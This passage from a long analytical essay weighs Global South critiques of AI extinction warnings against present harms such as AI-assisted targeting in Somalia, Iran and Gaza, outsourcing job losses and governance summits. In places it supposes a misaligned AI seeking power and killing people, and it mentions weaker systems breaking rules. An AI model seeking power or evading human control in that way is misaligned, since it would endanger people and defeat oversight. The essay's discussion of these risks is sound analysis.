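2. **Deadlier wars.** Leaders who can send machines instead of soldiers have less to lose by fighting. Armed groups would not have to build the weapons themselves, because foreign powers already supply drones to warring parties, as several stand accused of doing in Sudan.
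3. **Lasting dictatorship.** AI agents could watch and censor a government's critics around the clock. AI security forces would also be less likely than human ones to refuse an order on grounds of conscience or to overthrow the ruler. Many countries have no privacy law, or courts too corrupt to enforce one.
4. **Manipulation.** A system that knows a great deal about its user and talks like a friend could be very persuasive, and people in poorer countries tend to trust AI more.
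5. **Cultural subordination.** If businesses and governments everywhere adopt models trained mostly on Western text, Western norms will spread with them. Abungu and colleagues doubt that retraining a model on local data would change its basic outlook.
6. **Mass death.** A misaligned system could seek power at people's expense and kill a great many of them, possibly everyone.

Abungu and colleagues don't explain why extinction comes last, and their introduction mentions only the other five dangers. Extinction probably comes last because the other five depend on conditions that are worse in the Global South. Corrupt courts make an AI-assisted dictator harder to resist, and an economy built on call centres has more to lose from automation. A machine capable of killing everyone would not depend on these conditions, so people in Kigali have no more reason to worry about it than people in London.

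They nevertheless offer two Southern reasons to care about it. The first is that many ethnic communities in the Global South have traditions of caring for future generations, and extinction would go against those traditions. This argument is weak, since their only example comes from southern Africa and Northern traditions contain similar ideas. The second is that mass deaths in the South would be especially unjust if they came from a technology that Northern countries built and mainly benefited from. This argument is stronger, and it resembles the decolonial criticism of mines and data work, in which rich countries take risks and people who had no say in them share the losses.

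Abungu and four colleagues warn of extinction and make anti-colonial criticisms in the same paper, which is evidence that the two positions are compatible. They use decolonial studies to explain how powerful cultures displace weaker ones, and they treat the unequal history of technology as a reason to worry more about advanced AI.

Parts of the paper are weak. Its argument about manipulation relies partly on lower levels of education in the Global South, because studies of misinformation have found that less educated people are easier to deceive. But Pew found that less educated people were more concerned about AI, which doesn't fit the idea of a trusting and defenceless public, though a wary person can still be deceived by a persuasive chatbot. Abungu and colleagues also say that, to their knowledge, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated the use of AI. Five months earlier,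 Brazil's data protection authority had ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and it let the company resume only under conditions. That case was about training rather than use, but it suggests that at least one Southern regulator was more able to act than they thought.

### Local groups with Northern ties

Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, a Kenyan initiative that helps African researchers work on AI safety. Iradukunda is a former fellow, and their co-author Raqda Sayidali was a researcher there while studying at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Comparable groups include AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town, AI Safety Asia, and Condor Camp, which introduces Brazilian students to the subject. The *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*, a Spanish-speaking organisation that works on several kinds of catastrophe, has studied how Argentina could feed itself after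 a nuclear winter.

Critics can answer that such groups promote a Northern agenda through Southern representatives, and they have some grounds for saying so. When the paper appeared, Abungu was a doctoral student at Cambridge and an affiliate of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Iradukunda was studying at Harvard, and a third author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. A fourth, Duncan Cass-Beggs, ran the AI risk programme at the Canadian think tank that published the paper. The think tank has received money from the Canadian and Ontario governments and from Jim Balsillie, a Canadian technology businessman. Most philanthropic funding for AI safety research comes from American donors, so a group in Nairobi or Cape Town that wants to work on the subject has few local funders.

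Funders can shape a research agenda without giving orders. If a law student in Nairobi can get a fellowship to study loss of control over AI but not evictions around a cobalt mine, more people will study loss of control. The paper's main recommendation also matches the priorities of Northern safety organisations. Abungu and colleagues want governments to set up expert groups specifically on highly capable AI, and say that a general concern with AI isn't enough.

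On the other hand, researchers who were merely passing on a Northern message would hardly have put extinction last, behind unemployment, war, dictatorship, manipulation and cultural loss. It is also rather insulting to assume that an African lawyer who finds the case for AI risk convincing must have borrowed the opinion. Northern ties are common among the critics too. American foundations fund Gebru's institute, DAIR, and Mollema wrote from a Dutch university. If such ties disqualify ILINA, they also disqualify much of the decolonial literature. It is more sensible to judge both groups by their arguments, while remembering that both reached their conclusions while funded by others.

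### Southern names on the 2025 statements

In September 2025 the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in New York. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI behaviours and uses to prohibit. The former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, another peace laureate, also signed it. The organisations behind the call are based in Europe and the United States, but Ressa was its most visible advocate.

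People could sign the call without believing that AI might cause extinction, because it warns of engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations as well as declining human control. Ressa is best known for exposing how politicians and their supporters used social media to spread lies in the Philippines, and was prosecuted there for her journalism. Someone with that experience could reasonably want international limits on AI without being concerned about extinction.

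The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published a month later, is more demanding. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its preamble lists human extinction among the dangers. Two well-known signatories, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but most of the signatories who made headlines were American or European. The statement is therefore much better evidence of concern in the Global South if China counts as part of it.

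The names on these lists show that some respected people from poorer countries have considered these warnings and endorsed them, for reasons that may differ from those of an engineer in San Francisco. Neither list can show how common a view is, because campaigners choose whom to approach and they approach famous people first.

### Warnings and refusals as paternalism

In *A Tech-Optimist Global South*, Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, criticizes both billionaires who build bunkers and academics who urge people in the Global South to resist AI while writing their manifestos on MacBooks. Arora once asked a room of self-declared Marxists at a conference to raise a hand if they used nothing from Microsoft, Apple, Google or Meta, and nobody did. At a think tank meeting, someone with long experience in aid work asked whether connecting poor people to the internet merely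 feeds data extraction. Arora took the question to reflect an old assumption that people in Burundi need protection from risks that people in Europe can handle.

Arora's alternative is "rational optimism". After two decades of fieldwork in places such as Brazilian favelas and Indian classrooms, Arora argues that people there try AI because they have pressing problems and few other tools, and that "pessimism is a privilege for those who can afford to despair". For example, health workers in Nairobi's Kibera settlement use AI to help read low-cost diagnostic tests. An AI monsoon forecast reached 38 million Indian farmers deciding what to plant and when. In Brazil, Lucía, a Venezuelan refugee, wants to make videos about her illness for people in the same situation, and AI tools help amateurs like her script and edit them.

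Young people elsewhere seem to share some of this hope. The charity Restless Development and researchers at Makerere and Cambridge universities surveyed young people in ten African and Asian countries. Nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education, according to the South African technology site Stuff (2026).

The charge of paternalism is strongest against people who tell the poor to refuse AI altogether, because they ask someone like Lucía to give up something she values while giving up nothing themselves. It is weaker against the decolonial writers who campaign for data workers, because former moderators in Nairobi themselves went to court to seek compensation and fair treatment. Arora's account is of little use to someone whose main contact with AI is reading descriptions of torture for $2 an hour.

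However, decolonial critics can't assume that most people share their diagnosis. In the survey by Hampson and colleagues, 98% of Kenyans were concerned about their privacy online, a higher share than anywhere else. Yet 45% of the Kenyan and South African respondents expected AI to increase their personal privacy, and only 33% expected a reduction, compared with 51% in North America. These Kenyans and South Africans may be mistaken, but many of them see the matter differently from the critics who speak on their behalf about data colonialism.

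How strongly Arora's objection applies to extinction warnings depends on what the person giving the warning wants to stop. A halt to all AI research could deprive Indian farmers of better forecasts, and the people proposing it would mostly have reliable harvests. A ban on superintelligence would not affect the forecasts or diagnostic tests. If the danger is real, a warning isn't condescending merely because it comes from a rich country, any more than a foreign seismologist's earthquake warning would be. But it would be condescending to decide, without asking the people who stand to gain from more capable AI, how much risk they should accept for it.

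Arora also generalises about a very large group of people. "Excitement, not fear" may fairly describe the people Arora met, but it doesn't describe the Brazilians, Kenyans or Nigerians whom Pew Research Center interviewed, since fewer than a third in any country were mainly excited. Arora cites 80% optimism in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand from an earlier edition of Stanford's index, but these figures come from online panels, which tend to miss the poorest people.

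## Are harms in the Global South existential, and which risks should rank first?

Surveys can show which AI risks people fear, but not which risks governments should deal with first. Singh and Vale argue that military, economic and environmental risks from AI already threaten people in the Global South and are of "equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the dangers of superintelligence. If they are right, present harms deserve the same priority that the existential risk framing gives to extinction.

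### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Singh and Vale draw on disaster research, which treats risk as more than the size of the danger. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a reprint of a 2018 article, write it as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness that makes a society likely to succumb, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the contact between hazard and vulnerability, such as the number of those houses in an earthquake zone. In 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed at least 100,000 people in Haiti, while a far stronger magnitude 8.8 earthquake killed about 500 in Chile. The Haitian earthquake struck near a crowded capital full of weak concrete buildings, while Chile had enforced strict building codes for decades.

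Liu and colleagues think researchers have focused too much on spectacular hazards and neglected "boring apocalypses", in which ordinary weaknesses combine until civilisation collapses. One of their examples is the world's dependence on a few staple crops. They also suggest that unemployment and propaganda caused by AI could damage international cooperation so badly that governments fail to deal with other dangers.

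Singh and Vale use this approach to argue that the same technology can do more damage in poor states with weak institutions. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) similarly says that Africa may use less AI than other regions but could suffer more from it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the typical expert rated AI users as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks, and the companies that supply computing power and data as minimally vulnerable to most of them. The ratings compare roles rather than countries, but few of those companies are in poor countries.

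The formula is least useful for extinction. Liu and colleagues concede that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter for the most extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable. They don't put superintelligence in that group, but a machine able to kill everyone would belong in it. A less capable rogue system would do more harm in badly defended places than in well-defended ones.

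Liu and colleagues, whom Singh and Vale cite, widen the list of causes of an existential catastrophe but largely accept Bostrom's account of the outcome. Singh and Vale also broaden the definition of an existential catastrophe, so that the destruction of a Southern population would count as one. The formula can't show whether this broader definition is right.

### AI in war

Singh and Vale's first example is lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Their evidence is thin. They cite civilian deaths from American drones since 2012, but people flew those drones by remote control. They also cite a 2021 United Nations report on Libya, where one Libyan side used Turkish drones against another, but it is unclear whether the drones attacked anyone on their own.

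The evidence is now much stronger, though most of it concerns AI that finds targets for people to approve. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used software to search drone footage for people and vehicles. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 night raid by American special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack. The vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The American military rejected his claim of harm.

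Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. In Shabibi (2026), *Maven's dawn*, published by the monitoring group Airwars, the project's integration lead calls Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Maven's models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. This fits Singh and Vale's complaint that rich countries develop such systems and try them out on poor ones. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives Airwars' figures for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival:

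| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore came from the larger number of strikes, and about 19 from strikes becoming deadlier. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so it is unknown how many of the additional deaths Maven caused. President Trump had also loosened the rules on strikes shortly before by declaring part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The figures do not show that AI increased the harm, but they also do not support the claim that AI reduced it.

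By 2026 the American military was using AI on a far larger scale. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined satellite images, radar and intercepted messages, and it ranked targets and suggested weapons. On the first day, 28 February, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children.

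The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a military site. Some officials blamed simple human error, as did Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A later, unpublished Pentagon investigation also found rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, according to officials cited in Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). UN-backed experts included the school in a report on possible American war crimes, which also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

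American forces had made similar mistakes without this system. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) recalls a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. The strongest argument against the use of AI at Minab is that it helped officers choose targets faster than anyone corrected the old records.

Some of the people who make these systems also warn about extinction. Klare reports that in late 2024 the military combined Maven with Claude, a model made by Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the 2023 extinction statement. The government later barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It then recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace Anthropic. Fear of extinction did not keep either company out of military work, though Anthropic set limits.

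Gaza is the strongest candidate for an existential harm to a people. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) investigated Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants, and found that many civilians had apparently died because of it. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data implying that 83% of the people Israeli forces had killed in Gaza by May 2025 were civilians. That figure counts everyone not listed as a fighter as a civilian, so the true share may be lower. In September 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide, which Israel denies.

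Genocide is an attempt to destroy a people, so "existential" is not an exaggeration if the commission is right. But armies and militias have committed genocide with much simpler tools, and the 83% figure doesn't separate strikes that used AI from those that didn't. AI can supply targets faster than human analysts can, but people decide how many civilian deaths to accept for each target.

### Call centres in the Philippines

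Singh and Vale also predicted that automation would destroy much of the work that rich countries send abroad, and so threaten the survival of the people who depend on it. They used Philippine call centres as an example, citing a 2021 report that bots were already spreading quickly there.

Five years later, the Philippine outsourcing industry is still growing. The economist J. C. Punongbayan reports in The Straits Times (*AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026) that the industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, 3.7% more than the year before. A June 2026 review by the International Labour Organization also found that large-scale job losses from AI remained limited.

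There are some warning signs. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation has begun to take over tasks in both countries, and *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that revenue keeps rising while job growth slows. The Philippine industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks this is partly a correction, because the original target required an unrealistic 9.6% growth a year. American proposals to bring call centres home may also discourage hiring. Young people could suffer most. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has lagged, mainly because companies hired fewer of them. Such a drop in hiring would not show up in layoff figures.

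The 1.9 million jobs are about 4% of employment in the Philippines. Losing all of them would ruin many families and could cause a severe recession, but it would not wipe out the Filipino people. Abungu and colleagues fear much wider losses from more capable AI. But AI that could do most of the world's offshored work would be much closer to the systems that safety researchers fear, so anyone who expects those losses cannot also treat superintelligence as remote.

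The environmental example is even weaker as an existential risk *from AI*. Rising seas may make some low-lying island countries uninhabitable, but AI's share of the emissions that cause this is still tiny.

### A people and the species

Someone who uses Bostrom's definition would say that none of these harms is existential, however terrible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic rather than existential if it affects about a tenth of the world's population (now 830 million people) in many places but humanity could still recover. On this view, the destruction of a people is smaller in scale than human extinction, and humanity can recover from it.

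The difference in scale is real, but its importance depends partly on how much weight we give future generations. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought theeventual difference between the two wars was greater, because only the war that kills everyone would prevent future generations from existing. Someone who gives those generations no weight can still think extinction is the worst outcome, but only because it kills the most people.

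The point about recovery is less convincing. Humanity can recover from the destruction of a people, but if everyone who speaks a language and keeps its traditions dies, prosperity elsewhere doesn't bring them back. Calling the loss recoverable assumes that only humanity as a whole matters, which Singh and Vale dispute.

Indigenous writers make this objection from experience. In a 2018 essay, the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte argued that Indigenous people in North America already live in what their ancestors would have seen as a dystopia. Plenty Coups, a Crow chief in what is now Montana, told a biographer that when the buffalo went away, his people's spirits fell, and "after this nothing happened". In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear took this to mean that the Crow had survived but their way of life had ended, because the acts that had made it up, such as showing courage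 in battle, no longer made sense.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk partly supports the critics, because it covers a permanent loss of potential as well as extinction. If the definition is applied to a people instead of the species, conquest was existential for the Crow and many other peoples.

But what happened to the Crow differs from human extinction. Plenty Coups urged his people to adapt, and the Crow Nation still has thousands of members. Declaring a people extinct can itself be harmful. After Truganini, an Aboriginal Tasmanian woman, died in 1876, many Australians treated her people as extinct, and their descendants were told for much of the next century that they did not exist. Human extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild anything or correct the record.

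The term "existential" is clearest when writers say for whom a risk is existential. A war can be existential for Palestinians without being existential for humanity, just as politicians speak of an existential threat to a country. This usage accommodates the Indigenous reply, but it doesn't support Singh and Vale's claim that the two kinds of catastrophe are equal in magnitude.

### A future built on misery

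Singh and Vale have a better argument, which keeps Bostrom's definition. Bostrom uses "flawed realisation" to mean a technologically mature future that is bad beyond repair. Singh and Vale propose that this should include a future in which humanity avoids a hostile superintelligence, or even builds a benevolent one, but in doing so causes ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable people.

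If a later generation could end the misery, it would be a great injustice but not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Advanced AI might make the misery permanent by enabling the lasting dictatorship that Abungu and colleagues fear.

People would also disagree about how to judge such a future. Suppose that nine billion people flourished while one billion lived in misery for as long as humanity existed. Someone who added up everyone's welfare might say that humanity had achieved most of its potential, while someone who thinks no civilisation that rests on permanent misery can be a success would call it a catastrophe. The second view is at least as reasonable, and it means that solving alignment would not be enough, because an AI that perfectly obeyed a cruel government or a greedy company could still produce a flawed realisation.

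Singh and Vale weaken their case by saying that Bostrom fears losing only the ability to keep accumulating capital. Extinction would also kill billions of people who have no capital.

### Is superintelligence far off?

Singh and Vale call AI apocalypses "far-off", a common view when they wrote. The timing matters to their ranking, because people can more easily postpone work on a danger a century away.

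*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) defends this view more recently. El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, argued on 30 November 2025 that existential risk from AI was speculative because none of the steps towards catastrophe had occurred. No AI system had continually improved itself, and people had designed every major advance since 2023. El Louadi therefore wants governments to focus on observable risks, such as job losses and the concentration of power, rather than speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence.

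Some of El Louadi's evidence was weak even then. To show diminishing returns, El Louadi notes that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose almost fivefold. But the best models already scored around 90 out of 100, so large gains were no longer possible. El Louadi also lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" as an observed effect. That figure is a forecast, so it should count as speculative by the same standard.

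AI was also already helping to improve AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to write and test programs, had found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini. The gain was small, about a 1% cut in training time, and people directed the work.

Events in the year since have weakened El Louadi's argument. By late 2026 AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they wrote most of the code at leading AI companies. The entry for misaligned superintelligence in El Louadi's table, "none observed", is still correct, strictly speaking, but weaker systems, such as the rule-breaking ones that Rendall and colleagues cite, have begun to show some of the behaviour that people fear in stronger ones.

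People still set the goals of AI research and supervised most of it, so this was not the runaway self-improvement that El Louadi had in mind. Faster progress also doesn't answer Thorstad's objection to the argument about power-seeking. But many experts expect human-level AI within a decade, so it is no longer reasonable to assume that superintelligence is far off.

El Louadi's rule that observable risks should come first is sensible for some purposes. *Astra* (2026), a classification of 37 kinds of AI risk in Indian digital public services, leaves out superintelligence as too speculative for the systems India now uses. An official checking a school or lending app could do nothing about superintelligence. But if governments applied the rule to all risks, they would rank every unprecedented disaster, such as a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, last until it happened.

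### A worked comparison

If superintelligence might arrive soon, extinction can matter a great deal even to someone who ignores future generations. An invented example shows how much. Suppose that two programmes cost the same:

- **Programme A** reduces the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100,000.
- **Programme B** improves the lives of a million badly off workers by an amount worth 0.02 of a life each. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is like one extra year of good life.

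Counting only the 8.3 billion people alive today, the expected benefits are:

- **A:** 8,300,000,000 / 100,000 = 83,000 lives
- **B:** 1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000 lives

On this count, A does about four times as much good. But a critic can say that helping the badly off matters more than helping the comfortable, a view called prioritarianism. If benefits to the worst off count five times as much, B's total rises to 100,000 and exceeds A's.

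However, the worst off would die in an extinction too. If they are a tenth of humanity, the same weight has to apply to a tenth of the lives that A saves:

83,000 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 5) = 116,200

A is ahead again, but only just. Fairly small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Change to the example | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116,200 | 100,000 | A |
| A reduces the risk by 1 in 1,000,000 | 11,620 | 100,000 | B |
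| A reduces the risk by 1 in 10,000 | 1,162,000 | 100,000 | A |
| B is worth 0.03 of a life to each worker | 116,200 | 150,000 | B |
| The worst off count ten times as much | 157,700 | 200,000 | B |
| The worst off are a quarter of humanity | 166,000 | 100,000 | A |

In the last case, A ranks above B however much extra weight the worst off receive, because A would save 20,750 expected lives among the worst off alone, slightly more than the 20,000 that B would save. Concern for the poorest therefore does not automatically favour work on present harms.

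The reduction in extinction risk is the most important input and the one people know least about. Economists can measure the benefits of B by offering the programme to randomly chosen workers and comparing them with the rest, but nobody can do this for A. A reduction of 1 in 100,000 could mean removing a hundredth of a danger of 1 in 1,000, or a ten-thousandth of a danger of 1 in 10. If the whole danger were only one in a billion, removing it would save about eight expected lives.

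A safety programme could increase extinction risk. Training AI models on human comparisons of their answers began partly as safety research, but it also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell, which attracted more money to AI. Anyone who claims that a programme reduces extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 should explain why it doesn't increase the risk instead.

Vulnerability does change the calculation for disasters short of extinction. Suppose Programme A reduced the probability of a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity, again by 1 in 100,000. That would save 8,300 expected lives. If the victims were a cross-section of humanity, the fivefold weight would raise the benefit to 11,620. But if half of them came from the worst-off tenth, as they might in a pandemic that overwhelmed poor hospitals, the weighted benefit would be 24,900. The unequal vulnerability that Singh and Vale emphasise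 is therefore a good reason to protect poorer countries first from such disasters, but it makes little difference to how extinction ranks.

### What the sum leaves out

Totals can hide how much is at stake for each person. Programme B gives every worker 0.02 of a life, while Programme A gives everyone alive 0.00001. A worker would therefore lose 2,000 times as much if B were cancelled as anyone would lose if A were cancelled. Some followers of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks whether each person could reasonably reject a policy, would choose B for this reason, even if A did more good in total. But the same reasoning would stop a government from making roads slightly safer for everyone whenever it could use the money to help a few people a lot. Most people would accept some compromise between doing the most good in total and helping those with the most at stake.

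The planner in the example is also free to give the money away, but in practice some of it may already belong to someone. An employer who owes wages can't keep them and donate to a more effective charity instead. If Barakat is entitled to compensation for his arm, the Pentagon owes it regardless of how many lives it could save by spending the money on something else. Employers likewise owe compensation to data workers they have treated illegally or unjustly. In such cases Programme B is repayment of a debt, so it should not be weighed against Programme A.

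Responsibility also strengthens the case for reducing extinction risk. A company that builds a technology that could kill everyone owes everyone protection from it, just as a chemical factory owes protection to its neighbours. OpenAI can therefore have a duty both to pay its contractors' workers fairly and to avoid endangering the world, and meeting one doesn't excuse it from the other. The ranking matters mainly for uncommitted money and time, such as aid budgets, foundation grants and the agendas of international meetings.

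A Kenyan or Indonesian government could also object to a race to build superintelligence on decolonial grounds because of the lack of consent. Somalis did not agree to let the American military train Maven on footage of their country, and nobody asked them whether companies should try to build superintelligence either. Getting the consent of all 8.3 billion people would be impossible, and a rule that required it would forbid most new technology. But governments in the Global South could at least have a say in how much danger is acceptable, especially since most of the profits would go elsewhere.

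## What would the critiques change in global AI governance?

Southern governments already attend many official meetings on AI, but Marie-Therese Png, who co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, doubts that attendance gives them much power. In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) uses the term "paradox of participation" for cases where an institution admits people it used to exclude but leaves control of the money, the agenda and the final decision unchanged. For example, a summit could invite fifty African ministers and still discuss only the topics its hosts had chosen.

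Png proposes three roles for Southern governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The first is to challenge rules and institutions that protect some people at the expense of others. The second is to help decide what counts as a harm, because people who live with a system know things about it that officials elsewhere don't. South Africa's smart identity card, for instance, reminds some citizens of the register that the apartheid government used to classify people by race. The third is to offer other ways of governing, such as cooperation among Southern countries, or "co-governance", in which affected people share in decisions instead of only commenting on them.

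The case for listening to people who have experienced a harm is strong for present harms and weaker for extinction. Content moderators know better than ministers what the job does to people, but nobody has lived with a superintelligence. People in the Global South still have a claim to a say in decisions about extinction risk, because they would die too.

Png also points out that Southern governments and their citizens often want different things. The Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission, for example, took their own government to court over Kenya's digital identity scheme. If Kenya had been given a seat at a summit, it would have gone to that government and not to the groups challenging it.

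### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Four summits between 2023 and 2026 show how much the agenda can change when the hosts do.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main declaration | Main subjects | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Safety of the most advanced AI | Prominent |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Prominent, mainly in company promises |
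| Paris, February 2025 | More than 60 countries | Access, jobs, energy use | Marginal |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries at first | Access, growth, skills | Absent |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of losing control of AI systems. It also calls fairness, privacy and bias "critically important" and supports help for developing countries, but the joint work it sets out covers only the most advanced AI. Of the 28 countries, only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were African.

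Britain and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit together. None of the ten countries behind its leaders' declaration "for safe, innovative and inclusive AI" was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, though some countries from those regions joined a longer statement by ministers the next day. The most specific promise on catastrophe came from 16 companies, which agreed to set their own limits for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep it below those limits.

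India co-chaired the Paris summit and then hosted the first summit of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). More than 100 countries sent representatives to New Delhi. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the meeting as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

The two declarations support this. The word "risk" appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley text but never in the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade. The New Delhi text covers affordable access to AI, scientific cooperation, retraining and energy efficiency, and its main initiatives are voluntary. It doesn't mention data workers or mines either. According to MeriTalk, the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, signed this time, as did China,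 Russia and Iran. The declaration is unlikely to restrain any of these four countries, since all of them were willing to sign it.

The embassy's list includes 12 African countries out of 87, or 14%, compared with 11% at Bletchley. African countries make up 28% of UN members. Neither Nigeria nor South Africa is on the list. However, the number of endorsements later rose to 91, counting international organisations, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

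Judging by the New Delhi summit, hosting appears to give a government more power than Png's paradox might suggest, since India changed the subject almost completely. The summit's declaration no longer mentioned danger from advanced AI, but it did not turn to what decolonial critics had asked for, such as attention to exploited labour.

### The UN's panel and its first dialogue

The hosts of the AI summits choose whom to invite. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which are both meant to serve every country.

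The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's powers, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The UN's regional groups divide the members as follows, counting each person under the nationality the panel lists:

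| Regional group | Members | Share of panel | Share of world population (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 19% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 58% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 4% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 8% |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 37.5% | 11% |

Africa and Latin America have about as many members as their populations would suggest. Western countries have more than three times their share, and Asia accounts for most of the corresponding shortfall.

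Envoy Magazine's *The Illusion of Inclusion* claims that more than two thirds of the panel's members come from the Global North or hold dual nationality. Only 20 of the 40 are listed under Northern countries, if Türkiye counts as one, so the claim is true only if at least seven of the others hold a second nationality, which the list doesn't show. The magazine's point about where members work is stronger, since those listed under Nigeria and Saint Kitts and Nevis are professors in Canada and the United States, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

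The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Maria Ressa, who presented the call for AI red lines. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser for the report, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

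The panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), combines warnings that critics and safety researchers often make separately. The panel writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. It also writes that the Global South is more vulnerable to misuse because it has fewer resources to recover, and that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text. For example, a safeguard designed in California may miss a mobile-money scam in an East African language.

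However, the panel's mandate covers only the United Nations' "non-military domain", which excludes the use of Maven in Somalia and Lavender in Gaza. The panel also doesn't recommend policies.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In April, while governments were planning it, the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, asked for travel support so that their representatives could attend.

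The meeting's main product was a summary by its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia. They saw growing agreement on four points, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise for development has to be weighed against its risks; investment is needed to close gaps in computing power, data and skills; human rights matter throughout, especially the protection of children; and no government or company can govern AI alone. Few people would object to these points, which don't oblige anyone to act. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027.

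The Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in technology, reports that discussion groups at a related event in Geneva reached the same conclusion as Png four years later. The groups thought such bodies had created places to talk but had not moved "from symbolic inclusion to actual agency" for affected communities.

### What Southern governments want

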